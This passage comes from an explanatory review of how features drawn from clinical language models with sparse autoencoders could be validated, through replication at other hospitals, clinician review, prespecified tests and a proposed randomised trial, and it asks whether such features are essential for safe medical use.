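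Testing a feature at a second hospital would reveal some effects of local routines. Most of I87's 96 associations replicated elsewhere, 93 at the community hospital and 73 at the Mayo Clinic. The researchers applied the original dictionary unchanged, which is the right approach because a newly trained dictionary might not contain the same feature. They have also released the dictionary, so other hospitals can measure I87 in their own patients. Most features from MIMIC notes have not been tested at a second hospital.

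Someone also has to look at the patients' records or scans to find out what the feature represents. Radiologists did this for another Glyph image feature that predicted sepsis and that the automatic labelling had failed to explain, and they saw severely swollen, fluid-filled loops of bowel. Any radiologist can now look for that sign without the model. A stricter check would be to mix scans with and without the feature and ask the radiologists to pick out those with the sign, without telling them which scans have the feature.

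Such reviewers need written criteria. Metzger and colleagues describe a feature that fires on chest pain, ECG changes and troponin. They point out that one physician might name it "myocardial infarction" and another "unstable angina". Troponin rises in the first condition but normally not in the second, so the name affects which patients count as correct matches.

The outcome should be as independent of the codes as possible. CAST meets this standard by using deaths recorded in a registry, but Glyph uses ICD codes, which hospitals may enter late. Holland and colleagues suggest that clinicians review patients' records over time against fixed diagnostic criteria, and say that stronger validation would require studies that follow new patients.

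Finally, researchers should write down the feature, the threshold, the disease, the confounders and the analysis before they look at the new data. Glyph did part of this by settling on its list of associations before the replication tests. But it chose the ten additional confounders separately in each group of patients, so the adjusted analyses differed between groups.

A prespecified test is also much more efficient. A search through 604,185 pairs needs a *p* value below 0.0000000828, which corresponds to a result 5.36 standard errors from zero. A single planned test needs only 1.96. For an 80% chance of detecting the same effect, the search needs

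((5.36 + 0.84) / (1.96 + 0.84))² ≈ 4.9

times as many patients. A hospital too small to make a discovery may therefore be large enough to confirm one. If I87 passed all these tests, it would be a reliable predictor. To show that treating whatever it represents would help patients, researchers would still need a trial of the treatment.

### Are autoencoders essential for safe medical use?

Metzger and colleagues write that better interpretability through sparse autoencoders "may be essential" for using language models safely in medicine. In their example, a model recommends an unsafe drug. Features might show whether it ignored an allergy in the record or had learned a false association in training, and developers could then prevent similar mistakes. The paper describes autoencoders as tools for auditing a model after the fact, not for clinical validation.

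Their article reviews possibilities and reports no experiment on whether features make care safer. The word "essential" also implies that other safeguards would not be enough, so features would have to catch dangerous errors that simpler methods miss. For example, a hospital could check every recommended drug against the patient's allergy list without using the model's features. In CAST's best result for ClinicalBERT, deleting artifacts from the text worked nearly as well as subtracting features.

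A randomised trial would give the most direct evidence of whether features help clinicians catch a model's errors. Clinicians would review the model's recommendations, some with a list of active features and some without, and researchers would compare how many errors each group caught. If clinicians caught 50% of errors without the features and 70% with them, the trial would need about 90 errors in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the model is wrong in 5% of cases, each group would need to review about 1,800 cases, although researchers could use fewer by planting errors.

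The trial should also count how often the features lead clinicians to reject correct advice, or to accept wrong advice because the explanation sounds plausible. Labeling a feature for worsening symptoms "COPD exacerbation" could cause either error. A third group should receive a simpler aid, such as the passages in the note that most influenced the model. If that group did equally well, the autoencoder would not be essential. Mu and Chen have not tested their audit trail with clinicians, which they say would be required for clinical use.

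A single trial would not settle the matter for every hospital or patient. Metzger and colleagues recommend sharing the work of labelling features among several institutions, recording physicians' disagreements and continuing to monitor a system after it goes into use. Monitoring should include checks on different groups of patients, and these checks need a lot of data. When Sainsbury and colleagues compared their mortality predictions by race, their test data included 206 deaths among white patients but only 28 among Black patients and 10 among Hispanic patients. The features' AUCs were similar or higher in the smaller groups, but with so few deaths, the comparison could easily have missed a serious difference.
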